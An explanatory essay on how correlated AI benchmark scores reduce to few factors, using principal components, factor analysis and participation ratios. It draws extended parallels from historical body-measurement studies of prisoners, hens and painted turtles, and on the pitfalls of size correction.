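# Correlated benchmark scores and the few factors behind them: what body measurement can teach AI evaluation

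## How many measurements can carry few independent facts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics problems or repairs to real software, with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers seldom report one benchmark by itself. They publish a benchmark suite, a set of tests that they give to many models and report side by side, and readers treat each column as a separate piece of information. But the columns may carry overlapping information, as biologists found long ago with animal measurements. The length of an animal's shin bone rises with the lengths of its thigh and forelimb bones, and even with the dimensions of its head, because large animals are large nearly everywhere. Twenty such measurements contain far fewer than twenty independent facts. Statisticians have tools for estimating how many, most of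 them over fifty years old, and AI researchers now apply them to benchmark scores.

Google released its Gemini 3 model with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks, a typical suite. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, starts from that table. A reader would learn nineteen separate facts from the table if the benchmarks were unrelated, and only one if they all spaced the models out in exactly the same way. Real suites fall in between, but much closer to one fact than to one per benchmark.

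### From a score matrix to correlations

The data form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Shell measurements of painted turtles can be arranged the same way, with one row per turtle. Most score matrices have missing scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill 42% of the cells. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started from a leaderboard with 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and found 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks of interest. Zhu did not estimate any missing scores. The main tests use only those 96 configurations, and a supporting cluster analysis uses 409 configurations with scores on nine of the benchmarks. Epoch AI instead estimated missing scores from similar models.

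Benchmarks come in different units, so the analyst first standardises each column:

z = (score − column mean) / column standard deviation

Every column then has a mean of zero and a variance of one, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The correlation between benchmarks j and k is the average product of their standardised scores across the N models:

r = (sum over models of zⱼ × zₖ) / (N − 1)

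A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a model's score on one benchmark does not help a straight-line prediction of its score on the other, and at 1 the prediction is perfect. When every pair of benchmarks has a positive correlation, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold, which they first noticed in human test scores in 1904. Zhu's twelve benchmarks form one, with an average correlation between ranks of 0.79.

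### Principal components

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to take in by eye. Principal component analysis condenses them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance of the sum. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance while having zero correlation with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

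In matrix terms, if R is the table of all correlations, each component's weights v satisfy

R v = λ v

where the number λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of that component. Since each of the p benchmarks contributes a variance of one, the eigenvalues always add up to p, and a component's share of total variance is λ/p. In Epoch AI's data the first component takes about half of the total. All the weights that Epoch AI lists for it are positive, and they range only from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to a plain average of the benchmarks.

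### Twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose p benchmarks all correlate with each other at the same value r. Give them equal weights: each row of R then contains a single 1 and p − 1 copies of r, so multiplying by R stretches the weights by the row total. That makes the first eigenvalue

λ₁ = 1 + (p − 1)r

Any set of weights that adds up to zero, such as +1 on one benchmark and −1 on another, cancels the shared part and leaves 1 − r. There are p − 1 independent ways to choose such weights, so the other p − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021) derives this result for all matrices of this kind.

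With p = 12 and r = 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 9.8, which is 82% of the total of 12. The other eleven are 0.2 each. This toy case is close to Zhu's real data, in which the first component of twelve benchmarks accounts for 79.4% of total variance.

A share does not yet answer the question of how many. For that, analysts often use the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe as a soft count of the eigenvalues:

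participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D, and adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. In the equal-correlation case, the ratio reduces to p / (1 + (p − 1)r²). For twelve benchmarks, it takes the following values:

| Correlation between every pair | First eigenvalue | Share of total variance | Each other eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
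|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 36% | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 54% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.8 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 11.45 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.1 |

Adding more benchmarks with the same correlation hardly raises the participation ratio. As the number of benchmarks p grows, the ratio approaches 1/r², which is 1.56 at r = 0.8. With nineteen benchmarks, it is already 1.52.

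The participation ratio is the number of equally important, uncorrelated dimensions that would give the same overall concentration of variance, so it is not a count of traits or abilities. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) reports a ratio of 10.8 for 30 personality scales, answered by 617,180 Americans, which the test's designers had grouped into five broad traits. Measurement error raises the ratio by weakening correlations, while small samples lower it by exaggerating the large eigenvalues. Chun and colleagues show that the small-sample bias can be severe.

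### What the other 18% may be

The remaining 18% of the variance may matter too, because the arithmetic does not show whether it is error. In the equal-correlation example, each benchmark has a variance of one, of which 0.8 is shared across the suite and 0.2 is specific to that benchmark. The 0.2 could be error, such as random variation between runs or a lucky draw of questions. It could also be a lasting difference between models in some skill that only this benchmark requires.

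A standard correction for measurement error, which Del Giudice explains, makes the ambiguity exact. Reliability is the fraction of a benchmark's variance that is free of error. To estimate the correlation that two benchmarks would have without error, divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Three cases all start from the same observed 0.8:

- With a reliability of 0.8 for each benchmark, the corrected correlation is 1. The suite measures a single thing, and the 18% is noise.
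- With a reliability of 0.9, it is 0.89. Half of each benchmark's own variance is noise and half is real.
- With perfect reliability, it stays at 0.8, and all of the 18% consists of real differences between models.

The correlation matrix and its eigenvalues are identical in all three, so telling them apart requires measuring again. Chun and colleagues, working with recordings of brain activity, need two trials of the same stimuli to remove the bias that noise introduces into the participation ratio. Similarly, a benchmark can be run twice on the same models, preferably with new questions the second time, because repeating the old ones shows how much the answers vary at random but not how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen.

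A fifth of the variance is also not small in practical terms. Variance is in squared units, so 20% of the variance corresponds to 45% of the standard deviation. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the part specific to that benchmark has a standard deviation of nearly 7. Two models with the same general standing could easily score ten points apart on it, and a buyer who cares about that one task would want to know whether the gap is real.

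### Factors, and two kinds of share

Principal components summarise the scores and assume nothing about where they came from. Factor analysis starts from a model of their origin. A factor is an unobserved variable that produces the correlations, and each benchmark also keeps some variance of its own. With a single factor, the standardised score of a model on benchmark j is

z = (loading of j) × (the model's factor score) + (a part unique to j)

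A benchmark's loading is the weight that links it to the factor. Under this model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so every loading in the example is √0.8, or about 0.89. A general factor is one that all the benchmarks load on, while a group factor is one that only some of them load on.

A principal component has loadings too: the correlations between the component and each benchmark. They come out higher than factor loadings, because a component also absorbs some of the variance that is unique to single benchmarks. For a clean case, with equal loadings and each benchmark on one factor only, de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, give the relation

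component loading² = factor loading² + (1 − factor loading²) / (benchmarks per factor)

For the twelve benchmarks this is 0.8 + 0.2/12, or 0.817, which is the 82% from before. The factor itself accounts for 80% of total variance, so the choice of method matters little here, but it matters a great deal in a short suite with weak correlations. With three benchmarks and factor loadings of 0.5, the factor accounts for 25% of total variance and the first component for 50%. De Winter and Dodou add that components describe only the data at hand. Adding or removing a benchmark changes all the component loadings, whereas factor loadings can stay the same as long as the new benchmark depends on the same factors.

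Factor analysts often leave unique variance out of the denominator. They report a factor's share of common variance, which is the variance that all the extracted factors explain together. With a single factor, that share is 100% by construction, even if the factor explains only a quarter of the total variance. In Zhu's data, which cover 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, the first component explains 79.4% of total variance. The first factor explains 74.5% of common variance in a three-factor model and 100% in a one-factor model. The first figure cannot be meaningfully compared with the other two because its denominator is different. A reader who finds "the first factor explains 75%" in one paper and "the first component explains 66%" in another has to check both denominators and the number of factors before concluding that the two disagree.

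### How many factors to keep

Component analysis of benchmark scores always returns components, even when the input is pure noise, as *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) notes. Analysts therefore need a rule for choosing which components to keep. The best-known rule, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, on the reasoning that a component should explain more variance than a single benchmark does.

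Kaiser's rule would work in an infinite sample, where unrelated benchmarks have eigenvalues of exactly one. In a finite sample, chance correlations lift roughly half of them above one. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) gives the range to expect from noise as (1 − √(p/N))² to (1 + √(p/N))². For twelve benchmarks (p) and 96 models (N), that is 0.42 to 1.83. Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks is an extreme example. For models released since September 2024, the second eigenvalue is 1.88, which easily passes Kaiser's test, but the sample has only four models, and Krakauer treats the second factor as unconfirmed.

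Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff with a simulated one. The analyst generates several hundred tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data and computes their eigenvalues. A factor is kept if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position, and counting stops at the first factor that falls short. McArdle (2016), whom Horn had mentored, opened a talk on Horn's paper with a colleague's verdict that Kaiser's rule is the worst there is. A 2016 retrospective in Psychometrika describes Horn's original demonstration on 297 people and 65 measures of ability, in which Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9.

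Parallel analysis of benchmark data tends to keep very few factors or components. Zhu found one factor, and Epoch AI found one large component and a borderline second one.

These results are weaker evidence for a single ability than they look, because parallel analysis tends to miss strongly correlated factors. Suppose six of the twelve benchmarks depend on one ability and six on another, with all loadings at √0.8 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two abilities. A formula from Braeken and van Assen then gives a first eigenvalue of 9.32, a second of 0.68 and ten of 0.2. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both be expected to discard the second factor, because its eigenvalue is below one. The first component would account for 78% of total variance, almost exactly what Zhu observed. Retaining one factor therefore means only that the eigenvalues do not demonstrate a second, which may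 still exist.

### Components, causes and the choice of models

The same example shows why components should not be read as causes. Its first component is the average of all twelve benchmarks, and its second is the difference between the averages of the two groups. The method makes these components uncorrelated, but the two abilities that generated the scores correlate at 0.9, and neither ability is a component. Epoch AI notes that its own second component is also unrelated to the first "by construction".

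A large first component has no built-in meaning either. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 45 human psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and emotion regulation. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. As far as the researchers could tell, it partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences and how much it favours socially desirable answers. For benchmarks, Krakauer similarly distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical regularity and as a single capacity inside the models that makes the scores rise together. Eigenvalues are evidence that the scores rise together, but not that a single capacity is the cause.

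More basically, all of these methods describe differences between the models in the sample, not how well any model does a task. Adding twenty points to every model's score on a benchmark changes no correlation, eigenvalue or loading. When all the models approach the maximum on a benchmark, their scores have almost no variance left and, as Krakauer notes, become useless for factor analysis, although every model now has the skill. Similarly, a factor analysis of horses leaves out the number of legs because it doesn't vary between horses.

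The results also depend on which models are in the table. A sample that mixes early models that are weak at everything with recent models that are strong at everything will have higher correlations than a sample of models released around the same time. With a different set of models, the same twelve benchmarks could produce a much larger or smaller first component, so Zhu limits the conclusions to the 96 configurations with complete scores.

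## What body measurements show

### Bertillon's index of prisoners

In 1883 the Paris police began measuring the people they arrested. Offenders could evade a file arranged by name by giving a false name, so Alphonse Bertillon, a police official, arranged the cards by body measurements. Francis Galton's *Finger Prints* (1892) describes the system. Clerks first sorted the cards by head length, head breadth, middle-finger length and foot length. They divided each measurement into small, medium and large, with about a third of the prisoners in each class, which gave 3⁴ = 81 headings. Clerks then subdivided the headings by seven more body measurements, such as height and arm span, each with three classes. With seven classes of eye colour, the full scheme had 3¹¹ × 7 combinations, or about 1.24 million.

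That product is the number of available labels. It measures how well the index separates people only if they are spread evenly over the labels, which requires the measurements to be independent. Bertillon wrote that a considerable number of human measurements vary independently of each other. Galton disputed this in a lecture in May 1888, arguing that a tall man is much more likely than a short one to have a long arm, foot or finger. Some labels would therefore apply to many people and others to almost none. Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* quotes Galton's complaint in the lecture that nobody had yet tried to estimate how far the measurements depended on one another.

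Galton supplied the first estimates that December. Galton, in *Co-relations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*, used about 350 men measured at his London laboratory, many of them students. He put all the measurements on a common scale and read each correlation off the slope of a line:

| Pair of measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stature and height of knee | 0.9 |
| Middle finger and cubit (elbow to fingertip) | 0.85 |
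| Stature and cubit | 0.8 |
| Cubit and height of knee | 0.8 |
| Stature and middle finger | 0.7 |
| Head length and head breadth | 0.45 |
| Stature and head length | 0.35 |

All seven correlations are positive, but they vary widely. Among men of the same stature, the spread of a second measurement is √(1 − r²) of its spread among all men. For the cubit this is 60%, so a clerk who already knows a man's height learns much less from measuring his forearm. For head length it is 94%, so almost all of the information in that measurement is new. Galton reasoned that two parts of the body correlate because their variations are partly due to common causes, an idea that factor analysis later turned into a model.

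Only one of these pairs, head length and head breadth, comes from Bertillon's four primary measurements, and none of the data come from prisoners. Pearson credits W. R. Macdonell with the first correlations from criminal records, in volume 1 of the journal Biometrika. Macdonell also suggested a remedy, indexing people by "independent variates" instead of the raw measurements. This would spread people more evenly across the index, but it would not add any information to the measurements.

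### Galton's test on 500 people

To see how much the correlations mattered, Galton sorted 500 people from his laboratory by Bertillon's method. He divided each of five measurements (head length, head breadth, arm span, sitting height and middle-finger length) into three classes, which gave 3⁵ = 243 headings. An even spread would have put about two people under each heading, but 83 headings were empty and eight held 113 people between them. The fullest heading held 24 people, who had long heads of medium breadth and large arm spans, sitting heights and middle-finger lengths.

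Some unevenness would occur even with independent measurements, because Galton's classes were not exactly equal in size. His table gives the number of people in each class, so this effect can be separated from that of correlation. If the measurements were independent, we would expect the fullest heading to hold 500 × 0.416 × 0.402 × 0.396 × 0.386 × 0.288, or 3.7 people, but it held more than six times as many. 82 people were large in span, sitting height and finger, compared with an expected 22. Only 5 people combined a small span with a large finger, compared with an expected 39.

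The loss can be measured by the chance that two people picked at random share a heading. If the five measurements were independent, that chance would be 0.48%, the same as with 207 equally full headings. Galton's counts give 1.08%, the same as with 93, so the index was less than half as fine as independence would imply. Each independent three-way measurement triples the number of headings, so five would give 243, and 93 is equivalent to just over four such measurements. The loss is this small partly because two of the five were head measurements, which Galton recommended for their weak correlations with the rest of the body, and an index built from five limb bones would have lost more.

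To tell apart the 24 people under the crowded heading, Galton compared their actual head measurements instead of using the three broad classes. Two groups of five people were still hard to distinguish, so he rechecked their other measurements and added height and eye colour, which separated them. He concluded that seven characteristics were enough to distinguish all 500 people. The broad classes had mostly recorded whether somebody was large or small, and omitted the finer differences that identified an individual.

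Galton cautiously estimated that twelve careful measurements would distinguish at least 2,000 adults of the same sex, and added that the true number might be far higher. Comparing this with the 1.24 million doesn't measure Bertillon's error, because the larger figure counts labels rather than people, but it does show that having many labels doesn't guarantee that the measurements can tell as many people apart. The system still worked well in practice. By Galton's reading of the official figures, it exposed 562 prisoners who had given false names in 1890, and other methods exposed only four more.

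A new measurement adds most when it is unrelated to those already taken. Galton found no trace of a relation between finger patterns and body measurements, so he was justified in multiplying the number of people each method could handle. If body measurements, photographs and bodily marks could handle a register of 20,000 people, and fingerprints could handle one of 500 with the same effort, then the two together could handle 20,000 × 500, or ten million.

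### Wright's general, group and special factors

Galton's limb measurements correlate more strongly with each other than with his head measurements. In 1932, the American geneticist Sewall Wright modeled this kind of pattern. One of his examples used bone measurements from 276 white Leghorn hens, which the geneticist L. C. Dunn had published in 1928. The six measurements were skull length, skull breadth, two wing bones (humerus and ulna) and two leg bones (femur and tibia). The hens were fairly uniform, with a standard deviation of only 3 to 4% of the average for each measurement.

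Wright's model has three levels: general size, group factors for related pairs such as the two skull measurements, and special factors that each affect a single bone. Bones in different groups correlate only through general size, as in a one-factor model. The correlation between two bones in the same group also includes the product of their group loadings.

Skull length has a loading of 0.636 on general size and skull breadth 0.583, so general size alone would make them correlate at 0.37. Their correlation in the fitted model is 0.59. A head factor with a loading of 0.468 on both accounts for the other 0.22. The two head-factor loadings are assumed to be equal because a single leftover correlation cannot determine two separate numbers. The limb bones have much higher loadings on general size, from 0.914 to 0.958, and loadings of only about 0.2 to 0.3 on the wing and leg factors.

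Squaring a loading gives the share of a measurement's variance that the factor explains. Averaged over the bones, Wright's loadings give the following split:

| Measurements | General size | Group factors | Special factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skull measurements | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Four limb bones | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| All six | 71% | 11% | 18% |

These are shares of total variance. General size accounts for 87% of the common variance. The last column also includes any measurement error.

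The 71% is an average across measurements that differ widely. General size explains nearly all the variance in the hens' tibias but little more than a third of the variance in their skulls. Four of the measurements are of limb bones and two are of the skull, so the limbs dominate the average. If Dunn had measured six parts of the skull and one wing bone, a single factor would have seemed to explain much less of the variation in the same hens.

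The standard rules for counting factors would miss the groups. The correlations that follow from Wright's loadings have a first eigenvalue of about 4.57, or 76% of the total, and a second of about 0.71, so both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would keep one factor. Yet the extra correlation of 0.22 between the skull measurements is more than five times its approximate sampling error in 276 hens. Wright found it because he knew in advance which bones belonged together and looked for correlation that general size did not explain. He did not use the later principal components to find it. When all the correlations are positive, every component after the first must give some bones positive weights and others negative weights, and he saw no biological process that would produce such contrasts.

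The three levels also agreed with what breeders observed. *Size Inheritance*, a review of experiments, reports that Wright concluded from his analysis of size crosses that genes for size act chiefly on the embryo's rate of development, and therefore on the whole body. To a lesser extent they act on groups of parts, and to some extent on single organs. This gives the general factor in bones a plausible mechanism, which the correlations alone could not supply. The numerical split is less certain than the three-level pattern, because the corrected version of Dunn's records in *Morphometric datasets*, a public collection, does not exactly reproduce Wright's statistics.

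### Why logged measurements fall near a line

Wright's model treats size as something that raises every measurement, but it leaves open whether large animals have the same proportions as small ones. Usually they do not. The study of how parts change with size is called allometry, and Klingenberg (1996), in *Multivariate Allometry*, traces its basic formula to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1932 described one part of a growing body as a power of another:

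y = b × xᵃ

Here x and y are two measurements, and a and b are constants. Doubling x multiplies y by 2ᵃ. If a = 1, y doubles too and the proportions stay the same, which biologists call isometry. If a = 0.5, y grows by only 41%. As humans grow, the long limb bones have an exponent above one relative to stature, and head height has an exponent below one, which is why babies have relatively large heads and short legs.

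Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log y = log b + a × log x

On logarithmic scales, the exponent becomes the slope of a line. With three measurements, the animals lie near a line in three-dimensional space, and the same holds for any number of measurements. Pierre Jolicoeur proposed in 1963 using the first principal component of the logged measurements to estimate this line. The component is computed from covariances, without standardising the columns, because logarithms already put all lengths on a common percentage scale. The ratio of two measurements' weights in the component estimates the exponent that relates them. In Klingenberg's example from vole skulls, the weights for length, width and height were about 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so width grew in proportion to length, while height grew only as the square root of length.

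A vole with a high score on this component is larger than average and has a flatter skull for its length. The component mixes size with the shape changes that usually go with it, and would measure only size if all the weights were equal. Anyone who removes size from the data therefore has to specify whether they are also removing those shape changes.

The strength of the pattern depends on which animals are compared. Klingenberg distinguishes variation among individuals of the same age, variation during growth, and variation among related species. In growth studies, which compare animals from young to adult, the first component sometimes accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The direction of the line is usually similar, but not identical, across the three kinds of data, so a slope from growing animals cannot simply be applied to adults. The power law is also an approximation. Some growth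 curves still bend slightly when plotted on logarithmic scales, and plants often depart from it strongly.

### The painted turtles

A small dataset on painted turtles shows all of this with only three measurements. Jolicoeur and James Mosimann published it in 1960, in one of the best-known applications of principal components to animals. The public version gives the length, maximum width and height of 48 shells in millimetres, according to *Morphological Study of the Painted Turtle*, a page of adeverse's statistical software documentation. *Turtle Carapace measurements (Jolicoeur and Mosimann)* specifies that half of the turtles are male and half female.

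For the 24 males, the natural logarithms of the measurements have these variances (on the diagonal) and covariances, in thousandths:

| | Length | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.072 | 8.019 | 8.160 |
| Width | 8.019 | 6.417 | 6.005 |
| Height | 8.160 | 6.005 | 6.773 |

The total variance is the sum of the diagonal, 24.26. The components of this matrix are:

| Component | Length | Width | Height | Variance | Share of total variance |
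|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.683 | 0.510 | 0.523 | 23.30 | 96.0% |
| Second | −0.159 | −0.594 | 0.788 | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| Third | −0.713 | 0.622 | 0.324 | 0.36 | 1.5% |

This confirms the textbook figure of about 96% for the males. The three shell measurements have a participation ratio of 1.08, so by that measure they vary in barely more than one dimension.

A male one standard deviation above average on the first component has a shell about 11% longer, 8% wider and 8% higher than average. These percentages differ because the three weights differ. If shells kept the same proportions at every size (isometry), all three weights would be 0.577. Instead, width grows as length to the power 0.510/0.683 = 0.75, and height as length to the power 0.77, so larger males have narrower and flatter shells relative to their length. The 96% therefore includes both size and this change in proportions.

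The other two components describe differences in shape that do not follow the main line. A high score on the second goes with a high, narrow shell, and a high score on the third with a short, broad one. These differences are small. An increase of one standard deviation in the second component makes the shell 2% higher and 1.4% narrower. Although 2% is less than a millimetre on a shell about 40 mm high, rounding to the nearest millimetre does not fully account for either component. Rounding would add at most about 0.05 thousandths of variance to any component, and the third, the smaller of the two, has 0.36. Other measurement errors could be larger, but the public data contain no repeated measurements that would reveal them.

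### How the small components separate males from females

Comparing the sexes is another way to check whether small components contain real differences. In the sample, the females' shells are on average 19% longer, 16% wider and 27% higher than the males'. The difference in height is greater than expected from either the extra length or the males' allometry. For example, one male was 131 mm long and 46 mm high, while the three females that were 133 mm long were all 51 mm high. The females' height also grows almost in proportion to their length, with an allometric exponent of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the males.

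Pooling all 48 turtles raises the first component's share of the variance to 97.6%, because the pooled data include the size difference between the sexes. The second component, which mainly contrasts height with length, accounts for 1.8%, and the third for 0.6%. The male and female averages are 1.55 within-sex standard deviations apart on the first component, and 2.66 apart on the weighted combination of all three components that best separates the sexes.

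If scores within each sex followed bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between the male and female averages would misclassify about 22% of turtles using the first component alone, and about 9% using all three. The other two components together account for only 2.4% of the variance, but adding them removes more than half of the expected errors. Both error rates are rough because the females vary more than the males, and the second is somewhat too low because the weights were fitted to the same turtles.

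Reyment (1969) tested the difference formally by comparing males and females of the same subspecies using the squared generalised distance, which measures the gap between group averages relative to the spread within groups. The difference in the shell was statistically significant. The same method showed no significant sex difference in the American marten, so small components do not always contain a distinction of this kind, and it has to be tested for each animal and each comparison.

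Biologists face the same problem when two species overlap completely in size, because the largest component then cannot tell them apart. *Multivariate Discrimination by Shape in Relation to Size* notes that researchers have long wanted to distinguish species and geographic populations by shape, independent of size. Body measurements usually have few large dimensions, often only one, but the small dimensions can still separate sexes or species.

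## Removing size from body measurements, and the errors this can cause

The female painted turtles were larger than the males, and their shells were also higher for their length. To study a difference in shape like this, biologists first remove overall size from the measurements, which they call size correction. There are several ways to do this, and two reasonable methods can give opposite answers about the same animal.

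### Five methods and their formulas

All five methods usually start from logarithms. Here yⱼ is the logarithm of an animal's jth measurement, minus the average of that logarithm over all the animals, and p is the number of measurements.

The simplest method divides each measurement by the animal's size. James Mosimann, who had measured the turtles with Jolicoeur, gave this approach a formal basis in 1970. As Klingenberg (2016), in *Size, shape, and form*, explains, Mosimann accepted as a size variable any positive function of the measurements that doubles when all of them double. Length alone qualifies, and so does the arithmetic mean. The traditional choice is the geometric mean, the pth root of the product of all p measurements. On the logarithmic scale, dividing by it means subtracting an average:

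corrected yⱼ = yⱼ − (y₁ + … + yₚ)/p

Two animals with the same proportions then get the same corrected values, even if they differ in size. But if large animals tend to have different proportions from small ones (allometry), the ratios still correlate with size. Klingenberg considers this correlation inevitable when shape is defined as proportions.

Regression removes those typical changes in proportions too. It predicts each measurement from the logarithm of size, s, and keeps the prediction error:

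corrected yⱼ = yⱼ − bⱼs, where bⱼ = cov(yⱼ, s) / var(s)

Klingenberg's 1996 review considers regression appropriate when size is known from a separate measurement, such as body weight.

Without a separate measurement, many biologists use the first principal component as size and drop it. If its weights are v₁ to vₚ, then

corrected yⱼ = yⱼ − vⱼ(v₁y₁ + … + vₚyₚ)

In 1966, T. P. Burnaby described a more general method that removes any chosen direction from the data. When the data contain several groups, the direction should come from variation within the groups, and it must be the same in each group. Otherwise, a correction that suits one group will distort another. The method may not suit the painted turtles, because their shell height increases with length at different rates in males and females.

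K. M. Somers proposed replacing the first component with one whose weights all equal 1/√p, so that it represents size with no change in proportions. Putting those weights into the last formula gives the first one, so for logged measurements Somers's component and the ratio to the geometric mean are the same correction. This no longer holds if the analyst standardises the measurements. Klingenberg constructed three measurements that lie exactly on a line with weights 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which is strong allometry. After standardisation all three weights are 0.577, so the result no longer shows the allometry. Equal weights on standardised columns are therefore not evidence that the columns respond equally to size.

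The fifth method, from *Multivariate Discrimination by Shape in Relation to Size*, is for groups that differ in size. If the analyst pools the groups, the first two components, c₁ and c₂, may each mix size with shape. The method estimates size s separately, as the first component of the variation within groups, and then tilts, or shears, the second pooled component until it no longer correlates with s within groups. Apart from a scale factor, the sheared component is

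h = c₂ − k c₁, where k = cov(c₂, s) / cov(c₁, s)

with both covariances taken within groups. The output is one shape score per animal instead of a corrected value for each measurement.

### Four invented animals

The table lists four invented animals, two large and two small, whose width is always 80% of their length. The last two columns show how far each animal's height is above or below average after two of the corrections.

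| Animal | Length (mm) | Width (mm) | Height (mm) | Height, ratio to geometric mean | Height, first component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120.9 | 96.7 | 46.0 | −3.3% | +4.1% |
| B | 123.4 | 98.7 | 42.5 | −9.5% | −3.9% |
| C | 81.1 | 64.8 | 37.7 | +10.5% | +4.1% |
| D | 82.7 | 66.2 | 34.8 | +3.4% | −3.9% |

For animal A, the geometric mean of the three measurements is 81.3 mm. Its height is 0.566 times that, below the four animals' average of 0.585, so A is slightly flat by the ratio method. The first component of the logged measurements has weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and accounts for 98% of the total variance. An animal with A's score on this component should be 44.2 mm high, but A is 46.0 mm high, so it is slightly tall by this method. The two methods also disagree about D, which is tall by the ratio method and flat by the component method.

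Both answers are correct. A is flatter than the average of the four, as large animals in this population usually are, but less flat than expected for its size. Regression on the geometric mean also removes the typical change in proportions with size, and it puts A 3.5% above the expected height, close to the result of dropping the component.

### At most one size variable can be independent of shape

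Ratios to a size variable that is independent of shape would need no further correction, but a population can have at most one such variable, not counting its constant multiples. Mosimann and Frances James set out this theorem in 1979.

The proof is short if the logarithms have finite variance. Suppose that two size variables, G and H, are both independent of shape. If every measurement of an animal doubles, G and H both double and their ratio stays the same, so log G − log H depends only on shape. This difference therefore has zero covariance with both log G and log H, and so with itself. That means its variance is zero, so G is a constant multiple of H.

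The theorem does not promise that such a variable exists, or that it is a sensible measure of size. For the four invented animals, only one product of powers of the measurements is both a valid size variable and uncorrelated with the logged proportions:

height^1.64 / length^0.64

or a constant multiple of it. The exponents, 1.64 and −0.64, add up to one, so it meets Mosimann's condition. Yet it ranks C, which is 81 mm long, above B, which is 123 mm long. The geometric mean can take this role only in a population without allometry. "Size-free" is thus an incomplete description unless the researcher names the size variable, since proportions that are unrelated to the geometric mean will generally still correlate with length or weight.

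Researchers choose a size variable according to which differences they want to keep. *The radiation continuum and the evolution of frog diversity* divides measurements by body length, from snout to vent, instead of by the geometric mean. The other measurements were chosen because they were expected to differ with the frogs' ecology, so a mean that included them would have counted some ecological differences as size. Repeating the analysis with regression residuals gave highly correlated results, so this choice made little difference for the frogs.

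The choice of size correction mattered more for harvestmen, relatives of spiders. *Biomechanical Diversity of Mating Structures among Harvestmen Species* compares a correction based on the physical dimensions of each trait with one based on regression residuals. Under both, the force with which females close their genital opening was significantly related to the same three male traits. But one of those traits, penis length, explained 48% of the variance under the first correction and 14% under the second. Body size also loaded on other components besides the first, so dropping the first component would not have removed all of the size variation.

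### Artefacts from dropping the first component

In *Size correction in biology*, Berner (2011) tested the practice of dropping the first component on simulated and natural datasets. The method produced systematic artefacts, even when every trait was tightly correlated with size. The artefacts were strongest when there were few traits or when some traits varied much more than others. Berner concluded that biologists should abandon the method.

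A simple model gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Suppose each logged trait is

yⱼ = aⱼs + eⱼ

where s is true size and eⱼ is variation that has nothing to do with size or with the other traits. A perfect correction would leave only the eⱼ, which are uncorrelated. But the first component is computed from the traits themselves, so it contains some of each eⱼ, and dropping it removes that part too. If all the aⱼ are equal and the eⱼ have the same variance, each trait loses 1/p of its own variance, and every pair of corrected traits has a correlation of −1/(p − 1).

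| Number of traits | Response to size | Own variance lost | Correlation between corrected traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All equal | 33% | −0.50 |
| 6 | All equal | 17% | −0.20 |
| 12 | All equal | 8% | −0.09 |
| 3 | One trait responds three times as strongly | 82% for that trait, 9% for the others | −0.67 with that trait, −0.10 between the others |

The last column should be zero throughout. With three equally weighted traits, the corrected values must add up to zero, so an animal that is high on one must be low on the other two combined. These formulas do not depend on how closely the traits follow size, so tight correlations do not prevent this effect.

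Differences between groups spread across measurements in the same way. Suppose two species differ only in snout length, by 9%, and a researcher removes a size component that weights snout length and two other measurements equally. The species will then appear to differ by about 6% in snout length and by about 3%, in the opposite direction, in each of the other two measurements. Someone who compared the corrected measurements one at a time would report three differences, even though the species differ only in snout length.

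Five years after Berner's paper, Klingenberg still described dropping the component as "often very effective", and gave an example in which two groups overlap on both measurements but separate clearly after the correction. Both positions can hold because removing one direction leaves distances in all the perpendicular directions unchanged, so groups that differ in those directions remain distinguishable. But the meaning of each corrected trait, and of the correlations between them, becomes unreliable. The method can therefore work for telling groups apart and still mislead a researcher who wants to know which trait differs.

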